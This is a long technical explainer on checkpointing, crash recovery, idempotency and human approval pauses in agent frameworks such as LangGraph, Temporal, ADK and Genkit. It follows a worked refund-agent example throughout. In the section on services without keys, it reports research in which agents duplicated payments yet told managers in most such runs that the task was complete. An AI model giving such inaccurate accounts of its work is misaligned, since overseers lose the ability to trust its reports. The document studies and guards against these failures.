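A thread is the set of checkpoints that share an ID, and the shop would normally use one thread for each refund case. LangChain warns that new input doesn't clear a thread. If the customer asks for a second refund in the same thread, the data from the first is still there, including any field that records the employee's approval. A guard that reads this field would find an approval for the wrong refund. The shop can avoid this by starting a new thread for each refund or having Read clear the field.

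### The refund on its way to Review

By the time the $120 refund is waiting for the employee, its thread contains five checkpoints:

| Step | What has just finished | What it added to the state data | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nothing | Nothing | start |
| 0 | Input | The customer's email | Read |
| 1 | Read | A note that the customer wants a refund | Find order |
| 2 | Find order | The order record and the amount, $120 | Decide |
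| 3 | Decide | The verdict that the shop owes a refund | Review |

Review then starts, sends the employee its question and pauses. LangGraph attaches the question to the step 3 checkpoint, and the program can shut down. LangGraph saves the next checkpoint only after the employee has answered and Review has finished.

To continue a run, LangGraph loads only the latest checkpoint. Campos contrasts this with durable execution engines, an older kind of system for long-running programs, which slow down as a run's history grows.

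The manager can use these checkpoints to find how many of the 400 open cases are in Review, but LangGraph doesn't keep an index of where each thread stands. A program has to list the checkpoints of all threads, keep the newest one from each, and count those with Review as the next node. LangChain's separate server product can search for all paused threads directly.

Microsoft's Agent Framework also runs in super-steps. According to Microsoft, it saves a checkpoint at the end of each one, with the shared state, any open requests and the messages waiting for the next super-step. Its nodes, called executors, can also have private variables, and the developer must write the code that saves and restores these. Suppose the refund agent's Pay node counted payment attempts in a private variable and the developer forgot to save it. After a resume, the count would start again at zero, and the node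 could exceed a limit of three attempts.

### When one of two parallel nodes fails

Suppose the fraud check makes several model calls and finishes, but then the order lookup fails. The super-step is incomplete, so LangGraph can't save a new checkpoint for it. If LangGraph saved only checkpoints, it would have to run both nodes again.

LangGraph avoids this by saving each node's output as soon as the node finishes. It keeps these outputs in a second database table and links them to the last full checkpoint. When the run resumes, LangGraph takes the fraud check's output from the table and runs only the lookup. It merges both outputs into the channels once the lookup succeeds.

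These saved outputs help with recovery but are not full checkpoints. A developer can return to the point before both nodes ran or after both finished, but not to the point when only the fraud check was done.

### Full copies or a log

By default, each LangGraph checkpoint contains the full value of every channel. For a list of messages, this means that the first message is in every later checkpoint too. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each step adds 2 KB to the list. The full copies take up

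2 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40,200 KB

or about 40 MB, even though the agent produced only 400 KB of text. With twice as many steps, the total would be about four times as large.

The alternative, an append-only event log, stores only what is new at each step and would need 400 KB in this example. But to find the current list, a program has to read the log from the beginning and apply every change in order.

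LangGraph now offers a combination of the two. *Delta Channels* (Runkle, 2026) introduces a channel type that stores only the new items at most steps and a full copy every K steps, so the runtime goes back at most K steps to rebuild the list. In the 200-step example, a full copy every 50 steps adds 1,000 KB to the 400 KB of new items, for a total of 1.4 MB. The total still grows with the square of the number of steps, but far more slowly.

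Runkle measured the storage for a simulated coding agent with long messages and many files. Over 200 turns, full copies used 5.3 GB and delta channels used 129 MB, about 41 times less. For a lighter simulated agent, delta channels used 6 times less storage after 10 turns and 41 times less after 500. Both agents made a full copy every 50 steps, so the reduction can't go much beyond a factor of 50. The simulations used a fake model and kept everything in memory, so they show how much data LangGraph stores but not how quickly a real database could rebuild it.

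Delta channels are still in beta, and developers have to choose them for each field. They are already standard for messages and files in Deep Agents, LangChain's package for long-running agents. LangChain's *DeltaChannel* gives the current default as one full copy every 100 updates, but Runkle's announcement gave 1,000.

They also place a condition on the reducer. When LangGraph rebuilds a value, it may pass many saved updates to the reducer at once, although they originally arrived one step at a time. The result must be the same either way:

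reducer(reducer(s, xs), ys) = reducer(s, xs + ys)

Here s is the starting value, xs and ys are two batches of updates, and xs + ys is the two batches joined together. Appending to a list meets this condition, but averaging doesn't. Suppose a fraud score starts at 0 and the reducer averages the old score with all the new ones. If scores of 10 and 20 arrive in separate steps, the fraud score becomes 5, then 12.5. If LangGraph later rebuilds it from both updates at once, it averages 0, 10 and 20 and gets 10. A guard that sends scores over 12 to an employee would be true before the pause and false after it, with no error message.

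Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is closer to a pure log. An ADK agent reports each message, tool result or change of state as an event. According to *Runtime Event Loop*, the runtime adds the event to the session's history and saves its changes before the agent continues. The session also holds the current values, so the agent doesn't have to work them out from the history. ADK's *Resume stopped agents* explains that after an interruption, the runtime restores the logged results and runs only the parallel agents that had not finished.

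ADK has also run agents as graphs since version 2.0, which Google released for Python in May 2026. *ADK for Go 2.0* (Klopfenstein and Maddula, 2026) gives the example of a workflow that pauses for approval of a $200 refund. The runtime can reconstruct the paused workflow by scanning the session's history, even after a restart. The Go and Python versions use the same format for pauses, so a workflow can pause in one and resume in the other.

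### What a checkpoint can't hold

Before saving a value, a runtime has to serialise it, which means turning it into bytes that another process can read. This works for text, numbers, dates and lists, but not for an open database connection, because the connection exists only between two running programs. ADK's *State* tells developers to store a simple identifier instead and fetch the complex object when they need it. The refund agent should save the order number and open a new connection to the shop's database after resuming.

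In the workflow library from LlamaIndex, another maker of agent software, the entire snapshot fails if it contains even one value the library can't encode.

LangGraph's standard format covers many common types, but some, such as tables from the Python data library Pandas, need a fallback called pickle. Pickle can store almost any Python object, but loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. LangChain warns that an attacker who can write to the checkpoint database may be able to run code when LangGraph loads the data. Microsoft's framework also uses pickle in its file and cloud storage, but by default it loads only types on a list of safe ones.

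That list can't protect the refund itself. Someone with write access to the database could change the saved amount or change the next node from Review to Pay. The guards in the graph would not detect either change, because they use the saved data without verifying it. Microsoft therefore tells developers to treat checkpoint storage as trusted, private infrastructure.

### When the code changes while a refund waits

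While the refund waits a week for the employee, the developer may release a new version of the agent. Some workflow engines finish each run with the version of the code that started it. LangGraph instead applies the newest graph to every thread. A bug fix therefore reaches all 400 open cases at once, but the new code has to work with checkpoints that the old code saved.

A checkpoint contains the names of the next nodes but not the graph's edges. If the developer renames Review to "Employee review", LangGraph can't find the node that the $120 refund is waiting in, and the run fails when the employee answers. If the developer adds a Fraud check node between Review and Pay, the waiting refund will go through it, because LangGraph reads the new edge only after Review has finished. A refund whose checkpoint already names Pay as the next node will skip the new check.

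This also limits what a model checker can prove about the new graph. Suppose the shop used to review only refunds over $200 and now lowers the limit to $100. A $150 refund went through Decide under the old rule, and its run stopped with Pay as the next node. The checker can prove that no run starting from Read reaches Pay with an amount over $100 and no approval. But when the old run resumes, it goes straight to Pay, though nobody has approved the $150. The developer has to check the saved runs as well, or have Pay test the amount and approval again just before sending the money.

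Changes to the state data can do similar damage. LangChain's *Managing State Schema Changes Across LangSmith Deployment Versions* lists adding a field with a default value as safe and renaming a field as unsafe. When a developer renames a field, old checkpoints lose its data and the new field gets its default value. If the shop renamed "amount" to "refund_amount" with a default of 0, a $120 refund saved just before Decide would look like a refund of $0 and skip Review. LangChain recommends adding the new field, writing to both fields, and removing the old one when no open run needs it. The old field has to stay for months if employees can take that long to answer.

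Sometimes the developer wants older threads to keep following the old rules. In LangChain's solution, the developer saves a version number in the state when a thread starts, and adds a conditional edge that sends older threads along the old path. The developer can remove that path once those threads have all finished.

Agents written as ordinary functions are more fragile in this respect. When a run resumes, LangGraph reruns the function from the top and uses saved results for the calls that had already finished. It matches results to calls by position. If the developer inserts a new call before the point where the run stopped, that call may receive another call's saved result.

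The other two frameworks handle changed code more cautiously. According to *Visualizing and checkpointing workflows in Microsoft Agent Framework*, each Microsoft checkpoint includes a hash, a short value computed from the graph's structure, so the runtime can detect at resume that the graph has changed. ADK doesn't support changing a stopped workflow before resuming it. A new release of the framework can also cause problems with saved data. ADK 2.0 added fields to its events, so developers who store events in database tables with fixed columns have to change those tables before they upgrade.

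### Many copies of one email

With LangGraph's default settings, four of the refund's five checkpoints contain the customer's email and two contain the order record before the employee has seen the case. The manager can use these copies to look back at each step, but anyone with access to the database can also read the customer's personal details in them. LangChain notes that checkpoints accumulate unless the developer deletes old ones or sets a retention period.

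LangGraph can encrypt checkpoints, but the developer has to turn this on. Encryption protects the customer if someone steals the database. It doesn't reduce the number of copies, and every program that resumes refunds needs the key.

Deleting the email from the agent's current state doesn't erase it from storage. According to a reply in the LangChain forum discussion *DeltaChannel + RemoveMessage message compression*, removing a message changes what the model sees but doesn't shrink the storage. LangGraph records the removal as one more update, and the original text stays in the earlier data. The shop can erase the text by deleting the whole thread, but if the refund is still in Review, this deletes the pending case too. It can also keep only the latest checkpoint, but this works only if that checkpoint no longer contains the email, and the shop can't return to an earlier step afterward.

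Delta channels make partial deletion riskier, because the newest checkpoint may depend on updates stored with older ones. If a cleanup program deletes those updates, LangGraph can rebuild the list of messages as empty without reporting an error. Before deleting them, the program should write a full copy of the list into the checkpoint it will keep.

The shop can reduce the problem by keeping the email in its own customer database and saving only the email's ID in the agent's state. Deleting the email from the database would then make it unavailable through any checkpoint. But Read has to send the text to a model, and if the model's response quotes the customer, the next checkpoint and all later ones will contain the quotation.

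## Can an agent resume after a crash without repeating its work?

A resumed agent can skip every step whose result is already in storage. But if a step changes something outside the agent and the crash comes before the runtime saves the result, the agent may repeat that change when it resumes. In the refund agent, Pay is the step with this risk.

Suppose the employee has approved the $120 refund and the computer running the agent then loses power. What a resumed run does depends on when this happens:

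| Moment of the crash | Has the money gone out? | Next node in the latest checkpoint | What the resumed run does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Pay sends the request | No | Pay | Pays the customer |
| After the bank accepts the payment, before the runtime saves the result | Yes | Pay | Pays the customer again |
| After the runtime saves the result | Yes | Notify | Emails the customer |

The top two rows have the same checkpoint, an approved refund of $120 with Pay as the next node, so the checkpoint alone doesn't show whether the bank has paid. An agent will sometimes pay twice if it always runs Pay again, or leave the customer without a refund if it always skips that node.

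Rerunning a step whenever its result is missing is called at-least-once execution. A runtime could instead record the payment as done before sending it and never retry, which is at-most-once execution. The shop wants exactly-once execution, but the agent can't achieve this alone, because the bank and the checkpoint database are separate systems and a crash can always happen after one is updated and before the other is. Saving a note just before each payment starts would help a little. If the note were missing after a crash, it would be safe to pay, but if there were a note and no result, it would still be unclear whether the payment had gone through. The usual solution is to let the agent repeat the request and have the bank ignore repeats.

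If the crash happens in Decide, at-least-once execution costs only another model call, though the new verdict may differ from the lost one.

### What LangGraph repeats

When LangGraph resumes after a crash, it restarts the interrupted node from the beginning rather than from the line of code where it stopped, according to LangChain's recovery guide, *Durable execution*. Suppose Pay sends the money and then updates the shop's order database. If the crash comes during the update, the resumed node sends the money again. The developer can prevent this by wrapping each operation in its own task, so that the rerun uses the saved results of finished tasks. A task that had started but not finished still runs again, so a crash just after the bank accepts the payment can still cause a second payment.

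LangGraph sometimes repeats finished work too. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks with scripts that made no model calls. LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat effects after a pause for a person, but when Khan killed the process, LangGraph re-ran work it had already saved. CrewAI re-ran completed steps with side effects, although its documentation describes resuming "without re-running completed work". No two frameworks behaved alike, so a developer who moves an agent between them can't assume the same steps are safe. The tests show that these repeats can happen in particular versions, but did not measure their frequency in use.

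How much a crash can erase also depends on LangGraph's durability mode, which the developer chooses for each run. In "exit" mode, LangGraph saves only when the run finishes, fails or pauses for a person. It saves the refund's state when the run pauses in Review, but after the employee answers, it saves nothing until the run ends. If the computer crashes in Notify, the latest checkpoint still has Review as the next node, so the employee has to answer again and Pay sends another $120. If the crash comes before the run first pauses, LangGraph has no record of the thread.

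In "async" mode, LangGraph saves each checkpoint while the next step runs. This creates a small risk that the computer crashes during Notify, before the checkpoint showing that Pay has finished reaches the database. The resumed run would then pay again.

In "sync" mode, the Python version of LangGraph finishes writing each checkpoint before it starts the next step, according to LangChain's Python guide and its reference page, *Durability*. The JavaScript version has a setting with the same name, but according to LangChain's JavaScript documentation, steps can go ahead before the writes finish, and LangGraph waits for outstanding writes only at the end of the run. A crash during the run can therefore lose recent checkpoints, as in async mode. Khan also reported a defect in sync mode involving the order in which LangGraph saves a completed task's results.

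Even the strict version can't save Pay's result before Pay produces it. It does limit the risk of repeating work to the step that was running at the time of the crash, whereas exit mode extends that risk to the rest of the run.

Since version 1.2, LangGraph has let a developer stop a run after the current super-step and save a checkpoint. The shop can use this when it installs a new version of the agent, so that the restart doesn't interrupt Pay.

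### Running the code again against a log

Temporal is a durable execution engine for long-running programs. Its developers divide a program into a workflow, which is the code that decides what happens next, and activities, which do the work. As *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes, Temporal records every step in an append-only event history. The refund agent's workflow might look like this, leaving out Error and the employee's option to send a case back:

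```
request ← activity: ask the model what the customer wants
order   ← activity: look up the order
verdict ← activity: ask the model whether the shop owes a refund
if verdict is "yes" and order.amount > 100:
    verdict ← wait for the employee's answer
if verdict is "yes":
    activity: send the money
activity: tell the customer the outcome
```

If the computer crashes after the employee approves, another computer runs this code from the first line. When the code reaches an activity that has a result in the log, the engine returns that result without performing the activity. The code therefore passes quickly through the first three activities and the employee's answer, and its variables get the same values as before. It then reaches "send the money", which has no result in the log, and performs it. The engine restores the program's position by rerunning the code, whereas LangGraph would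 load a checkpoint.

This works only if the workflow is deterministic, meaning it makes the same choices whenever it gets the same results. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days and the workflow checks today's date. The code approves a refund on day 29, the computer crashes, and on day 31 the rerun refuses the refund and no longer matches the log. *Durable Execution*, by Diagrid, which sells this kind of system, therefore tells developers to put timestamps, random values and network calls inside activities. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a runtime with a strict mode that detects mistakes such as reading the clock in workflow code. It reruns the code, compares the new events with the recorded ones, and reports the first difference.

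Model calls have to be activities for the same reason. If the workflow called the model directly, the model might refuse a refund on the rerun even though the log shows that an employee approved it. When the call is an activity, the engine returns the model's original verdict.

*LogAct* (2026), a paper on making agents reliable with shared logs, points out that durable workflows expect a control flow fixed in advance, while a model chooses an agent's path as it goes. A plain agent loop can still recover from a crash by rerunning from its log, because the loop's code is fixed and short. It calls the model, runs the tool that the model names, and repeats. With every response in the log, a rerun makes the same choices in the same order.

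### Two approaches that are merging

LangChain considered building on a durable execution engine and decided against it, partly because these engines slow down on long histories. Rerunning a program with 500 recorded steps means going through 500 results. Campos also objected in 2025 that the engines couldn't stream a model's output to the user as it appeared and that they added a delay between steps that chatbot users would notice. Temporal addresses the slowdown with a feature called continue-as-new, which ends the log and starts a fresh one from the current data. This data serves much the same purpose as a checkpoint.

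The case for the engines comes largely from companies that sell them. In *LangGraph in production*, Ruhe, Hyde and Strauch (2026) write for Temporal that "checkpoints are not durable execution". When the process running a LangGraph agent dies, the checkpoint preserves the data, but another program has to notice the failure, decide where to re-enter the graph and restart it. Temporal benefits from this argument, but it is right about the LangGraph library. To resume, the developer's own code has to call the graph again with the same thread ID and no new input. Campos also writes that a task queue for retrying runs was out of scope for the library, and that LangChain built a separate platform to provide one.

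However, restarting a run doesn't prevent duplicates, and the engines have the same gap between the payment and the save. Diagrid says the runtime may repeat the charge if the process dies after the payment provider has acted but before the runtime has recorded the result.

Developers can now use LangGraph and an engine together. In July 2026, Temporal released a public preview of a plugin that runs a LangGraph graph as a workflow and can run each node as an activity. Without such support, the graph may fail to run inside the restricted environment that Temporal uses for deterministic code, as happened with one pairing of versions tested in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026). A developer could avoid this by putting the whole graph inside a single activity, but Temporal saves only when an activity ends, so a crash in Notify would send the refund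 back to Read.

Microsoft followed in November with *Introducing Azure Durable Task for LangGraph agents* (tamirdresher, 2026), a blog post announcing another public preview. The developer attaches Microsoft's scheduler to an existing graph. LangGraph's checkpointer still stores the state, while the scheduler handles retries and moves the run to another worker (a process that can run the agent) if the first one fails. The developer can give a tool its own retry limit, such as three attempts. The post's screenshots show a run that finished normally, so they don't demonstrate a recovery.

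The post warns that activities run at least once, not exactly once, so retries at Pay could still send the money more than once. To prevent this, the scheduler gives each call an identifier, "durable_call_id", which a tool can pass to the outside service so that it can recognise a repeat. The scheduler also saves inputs and outputs in its own history, so a shop that deletes a customer's email has to check there too.

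### Who stops the second payment?

An identifier used in this way is an idempotency key. It has to stay the same for every attempt at one operation. For refund case 4711, it works like this:

1. The agent saves the key "refund-4711" before it enters Pay.
2. Pay sends the bank a request for $120 with this key.
3. The bank has no record of the key, so it makes the payment and stores the key with the result.
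4. The agent crashes, resumes, and sends the same request with the same key.
5. The bank finds the key, moves no money, and returns the stored result. The agent saves it and goes on to Notify.

The bank has to enforce the key and record it in the same database transaction as the payment. Otherwise, a crash at the bank could leave one recorded without the other.

The agent must choose a key that stays the same after a crash. A random number generated inside Pay won't work, because LangGraph restarts the node from its beginning and the node generates a new number. Microsoft's identifier stays the same after a crash, but it identifies a call rather than a refund. If the refund agent went through Error and came back to Pay, the new call would probably have a new identifier, and the bank would pay again. Using the case number as the key avoids both problems.

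Letting the model decide what to rerun after a failure is risky. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write code to operate simulated apps. A block of code might add an item to a shopping cart, create an address, and then fail while placing the order. The agent gets an error, rewrites the block and runs it again, although the first run already added the item and created the address. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of such recoveries did harm, and two thirds of the harmful ones in their sample duplicated something. Most of the runs came from older or smaller models. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, they required an identifier for every write, but harm did not fall because the model made up a new identifier when it repeated an operation.

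They also found that keys computed from the content of a request would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But these keys would also have matched necessary writes in 30 cases, such as adding a product to the cart again after clearing it. In the refund agent, a key made from the customer's name and the amount would block a second, legitimate refund of $120.

Newer models handle keys better. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models on tasks with six simulated services and broke the connection in various ways. Few of the services accepted keys at first, and 28% of runs produced a duplicate. After Li changed the services so that every write that needed a key accepted one, agents attached a key in 98% of cases and duplicates fell to 4% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or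 changed the key for the retry, for example by appending "-retry1". A runtime that supplies the key itself would prevent both mistakes.

### When the service has no keys

Without a key, the agent can ask the bank whether the payment exists before it tries again. In Li's tests, this worked well when the service had carried out the request and only the reply was lost. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of these runs. When the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked too early, found nothing, and sent it again.

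Li proves that checking can't solve this. Suppose a request times out at time t₀. It may be lost for good, or the bank may carry it out later, at t₀ + δ. The agent can't tell these cases apart before t₀ + δ. To finish the task if the request was lost, the agent has to resend it eventually, say by t₀ + T. If δ is longer than T, the agent also resends a request that was only delayed, and the bank pays twice.

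The proof doesn't apply if the bank guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ after the timeout. If payments also take a time λ to show up in the bank's records, the agent can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then check. With the 90-second delay, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. When the surrounding software attached keys automatically, 94% of runs succeeded in a minute and a half.

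The strongest models duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to look up the result. They usually asked a person instead, and they duplicated 13% of the affected writes. With a lookup available, they duplicated about 30%, because they relied on records that didn't yet show the action. Automatic retries in the connection software repeated requests before the model received any sign of a failure, which cut the share of correct runs from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a manager who read only the final reports would rarely learn of the duplicate.

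### Preventing a duplicate and finishing the job

Li's experiments broke connections but did not kill the agent's own process. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, did both, using a purpose-built runtime and a small local database as the outside service. The full version of the runtime records each action in a ledger before taking it, sends a key with the action, and after a crash queries the service to find out what happened. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full version never repeated an action, while three simpler versions each did so 117 times.

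Xu then removed parts of the runtime. Without the ledger functions, it still produced no duplicates but recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version. With the ledger but without the check after a crash, it again produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash followed the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. A refund agent without this check wouldn't pay twice, but it also wouldn't tell the customer that the money was on its way.

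This result depends partly on Xu's design, in which the runtime doesn't resend an unfinished action. Li proves that resending with the same key until the service answers is enough, provided that the service acts only once on requests with the same key. The ledger and the check matter most when the service can't guarantee this.

The full runtime handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. Xu reused saved model responses, so this comparison leaves out the seconds an agent usually spends waiting for a model. The slowdown in a real agent would probably be much smaller. The runtime also would not mark an action as finished without a complete record. When Xu made record writes fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved.

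A developer can test whether an agent repeats its work by crashing it deliberately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends choosing the retried step with the most dangerous side effect and killing the worker after the effect has happened but before the runtime has recorded it. The resumed run should then return the earlier result, leave outside systems in the same state, or stop and report that the outcome is unknown. For the refund agent, the developer would kill the process just after the bank's test system accepts the $120 refund, then restart it and count the payments.

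## How does an agent pause for a human decision?

The $120 refund may wait in Review for a week, so the agent saves a checkpoint and stops. Cloudflare's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approvals that can wait this way for months or longer. If the program instead kept running until the employee answered, it would lose every waiting refund at the next restart or release.

LangGraph calls such a pause an interrupt. It works only if the developer has attached a component that saves checkpoints. The simplest such component keeps them in memory, which is fine for a test but loses the paused refund when the process ends.

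### From question to answer

LangChain's *Interrupts* explains the mechanism. For the refund, it works like this:

1. Review calls the function `interrupt` with a question, such as "Refund $120 for case 4711?"
2. The function raises an exception, an error signal that makes Python abandon the node's code at that line.
3. The runtime catches the exception, saves the state, and returns the question to the program that started the run.
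4. That program shows the question to the employee and can then shut down.
5. When the employee answers, a program calls the graph with the same thread ID and the answer.
6. LangGraph loads the checkpoint and starts Review again from its first line, as it does after a crash.
7. When the code reaches `interrupt` this time, the function returns the answer instead of raising an exception, and Review continues.

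The pause fails if the developer has wrapped the call in code that catches all errors. The exception then never reaches the runtime, and Review continues without an answer. If the answer variable started out as "approve", the money would go out. The Python version of Genkit, Google's agent framework, uses a type of exception that an ordinary catch-all doesn't catch, according to its documentation page *Agent interrupts*.

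LangGraph also has breakpoints, which stop a run before or after a node that the developer names. A breakpoint before Pay would stop every refund, including the $40 ones, whereas an interrupt is ordinary code and can depend on the amount. Because a breakpoint stops the run between nodes, no code runs twice. But a breakpoint doesn't include a question for the person, and the program resumes the run without passing in an answer. LangChain recommends breakpoints for debugging and advises against using them for human decisions.

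### Code before the question runs twice

Everything above the interrupt in Review runs once when the refund arrives and again when the employee answers. Suppose the shop lets the model suggest an amount, because some customers should get only part of their money back, and the developer writes Review like this:

```
Review (faulty):
    amount ← ask the model how much to refund
    email the employee: "Case 4711 is waiting"
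    answer ← interrupt("Refund " + amount + "?")
    if answer is "approve": save amount, go to Pay
    otherwise: go to Notify
```

The model returns a suggested payment of $120, and the employee approves it. Review then starts again from the top and calls the model a second time, which now returns $150. The employee gets a second email about the case they just decided. `interrupt` immediately returns "approve", so Pay sends $150, an amount the employee never saw.

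In a correct version, the suggestion and the email have their own nodes:

```
Decide:
    amount ← ask the model how much to refund
    save amount, go to Alert

Alert:
    email the employee: "Case 4711 is waiting"
    go to Review

Review (correct):
    answer ← interrupt("Refund " + saved amount + "?")
    if answer is "approve": go to Pay
    if answer is "send back": go to Decide
    otherwise: go to Notify
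```

LangGraph has already saved the amount when Review starts, so the second pass builds the same question from the same number. Alert has finished by then and doesn't run again. (A crash in the middle of Alert could still send two emails, just as a crash in Pay can send two payments.)

If Review called a second graph and the pause happened inside it, both the inner node and Review would start again from the top.

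Anthony complained about this behaviour in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum. Anthony's team saw duplicate log lines on every resume and would have to split nodes in two to make some work run only once, which felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime". Anthony asked whether a node could detect that it was resuming, and a respondent said there was no supported way. LangGraph's internal flag for resuming also turns on when a failed node retries. The respondent called the repeated execution "the contract", and LangChain's current guide still describes it, so a fix is unlikely.

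Some other frameworks offer what Anthony wanted. Genkit's tools also restart from the beginning after a pause, but in the Go version a tool receives an empty value on the first run and the person's answer on the second, so its code can distinguish the two runs. CloudWeGo's *Eino*, a manual for another Go framework, describes pauses in which a node saves its own data and gets it back when it resumes. With Eino, Review could keep the suggested $120 without a separate node.

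### Which answer belongs to which question?

A node can call `interrupt` several times to put different questions to a person. LangGraph keeps the answers in a list and matches them to the `interrupt` calls in the order the code reaches them. This works only if the calls come in the same order on every pass.

Suppose Review checks the shop's fraud database. If it finds a warning, it asks "Is this a false alarm?" and then "Approve the refund?" The employee answers "yes" to the first question, and the fraud team removes the warning before the employee answers the second. The employee then answers "no" to the second question, and Review starts again. It finds no warning, so it skips the first question. "Approve the refund?" is now the first question the code reaches, so LangGraph gives it the first saved answer, "yes", and the refund goes out although the employee refused it.

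A loop inside a node also causes trouble. Suppose the employee has to give a reason, a model checks whether the reason is clear, and Review keeps asking until it is. The first answer makes the node run through one round again, the second answer two rounds, and so on. After n answers, the total is

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

Five answers therefore cause 15 model calls instead of 5. (This growth is quadratic, although one version of LangChain's guide called it exponential.) When a call is repeated, the model might also accept a reason it had rejected the first time, and the loop would then end with the wrong answer.

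LangChain solves this by asking only once per node. If the reason is unclear, Review saves a new question in the state data and finishes, and a conditional edge leads back to it. After each answer, only the latest round is repeated.

When several nodes pause at the same time, a program can answer them together by attaching each answer to the ID of its question. For a long time, this didn't work for tools running in parallel inside one node. AbhinaavRamesh demonstrated the bug in *interrupt() calls in parallel tools generate identical IDs, making multi-interrupt resume impossible* with three tools that each needed approval to draw a shape. LangGraph computed the ID from the node alone, so all three questions had the same ID. The program could therefore give only one answer, and two of the tools stayed stuck.

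LangGraph version 1.2.20, from 5 November 2026, gives each interrupt its own ID, according to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the official notes. This removes the cause that AbhinaavRamesh identified. But LangChain still tells developers to keep the questions inside a node in a fixed order, so the fraud example remains a risk. The Strands Agents toolkit also reruns code after a pause, but it matches every answer to its question by ID.

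Version 1.2.20 also introduced a strict mode that rejects answers to questions that are no longer open. Suppose two employees have the $120 case open. One sends it back to Decide, and it returns to Review with a new amount of $150. The other, still on the old page, clicks "approve". If the program passes only the thread ID and the answer to LangGraph, LangGraph treats the click as approval of the $150.

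### What the employee can answer

In most systems, a person can approve an action, reject it, edit it, or supply missing information. For example, the employee reviewing the refund could lower the amount to $80 before approving, or write that the customer has sent a photo of the damage and return the case to Decide.

The program has to interpret the person's answer correctly. In LangChain's basic example, the node goes ahead if the answer counts as true, and Python treats any non-empty text as true. If the employee's form sent the word "no" as text, the node would still go ahead.

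Since version 1.2.12, a LangGraph developer can send a definition of the expected answer along with the question. For the refund, the definition might require "approved" to be true or false and "amount" to be a number. A client program can build a form from it. If the developer writes the definition as a Python type, LangGraph also checks the answer before Review receives it, and the employee can correct and resend an answer that fails. If the definition is in JSON Schema, a common format for describing data, LangGraph passes it to the client but doesn't check the answer.

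An answer can have the correct type and still be wrong. If the employee types 1200 instead of 120, the answer is still a valid number, and the refund agent has no guard between Review and Pay to catch the mistake. The developer should have Pay compare the amount with the price in the order record. LangChain's ready-made approval component has a similar safeguard for tool calls. According to LangChain, the component can pause separately for each call since version 1.4.6 of the LangChain library. When it does, an employee can edit the arguments but can't switch to a different tool, and the edited arguments must still fit the tool's definition.

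Sometimes people make the decision in another system. For example, the shop's finance department might approve refunds in its accounting program. LangChain's current guide recommends submitting the request in one node, saving its ID, and pausing in a separate node. If one node did both, every resume would submit the request again. When someone resumes the run, the agent looks up the request in the accounting program and pauses again if it is still pending. The agent shouldn't treat the resume message as approval, because it shows only that someone has come back to the case. If the amount changes, the agent has to submit a new request, because finance approved the old amount.

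### When the answer comes a week later

The checkpoint holds the order record as it was when the pause began. During the week, the customer's bank may have reversed the original card payment, or another employee may have refunded the customer by hand. LangChain therefore advises developers to read prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause, before any action with a side effect. Pay should look up the order again just before it sends the money.

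The employee, however, approved the case as it looked a week ago. If the agent finds in Pay that the customer has already received $50, it shouldn't send the remaining $70 without asking the employee again. The agent can save the facts it showed to the employee, compare them with the new ones, and return to Review if they differ. The developer can limit the comparison to facts that affect the decision, so that the employee isn't asked again over trivial changes.

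Policy changes are harder to handle. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 while a refund is waiting for approval, the customer could lose the refund because of the employee's delay. The shop has to decide whether to apply the policy from the day of the request or the day of the payment, and the agent needs the request date in its state data to follow that decision.

LangGraph waits indefinitely and Genkit's pauses have no expiry date, so some pauses never end. Cloudflare recommends setting a limit. Its example sends a reminder after 4 hours, passes the case to a manager after 24 hours, and gives up after 7 days. When the time runs out, the waiting function returns nothing, and the code has to treat this as a missing answer, because a refund agent that checked only for the word "reject" would pay the refund without approval.

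### Who sent the answer?

An approval usually reaches the agent as a message from a web page or an app, and someone could forge or alter that message.

Genkit accepts two kinds of reply to a paused tool call. With "respond", the client program supplies the tool's result and the tool doesn't run. With "restart", the tool runs again on the server. Genkit's runtime compares either reply with the session's history before acting on it. A response must match the name and reference of a paused request, and a restart must also have the same input as the original request. If the model asked to send $50 and a client sent back a restart for $5,000, Genkit would reject it.

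The Go version has an exception that allows people to edit a request. A restart can contain a new input if it also includes the original one, and the runtime compares only the original with the history. A forged restart could therefore include the original $50 and a new input of $5,000. Genkit leaves it to the developer to reject edited restarts from callers who shouldn't change the input.

The Go version also accepts replies only to the model's most recent response. References are unique only within one response, so if it searched the whole history, it could match a forged restart to an earlier call that the agent had already settled.

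All these checks depend on a trustworthy history. In one mode of TanStack's web toolkit, the server reconstructs the open questions from a history that the client submits. TanStack warns that this mode has no replay protection, so a client could send the same approval twice.

Matching an approval to the request doesn't prove who gave it. If a customer could reach the function that resumes runs, they could approve their own refund with matching details. Cloudflare's guide suggests keeping a permanent record of who made each decision, when and why, and shows how to require several people's approval for sensitive actions. But in its sample code, the caller supplies the approver's name, and the sample web page sends "admin". Without further checks, one person could approve twice under two names. The server should take the name from the employee's login.

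### Stopping an agent in the middle of a node

An interrupt happens only where the developer has put one. If an employee notices that the agent is making a mistake in Find order, they can't use the interrupt in Review to stop it.

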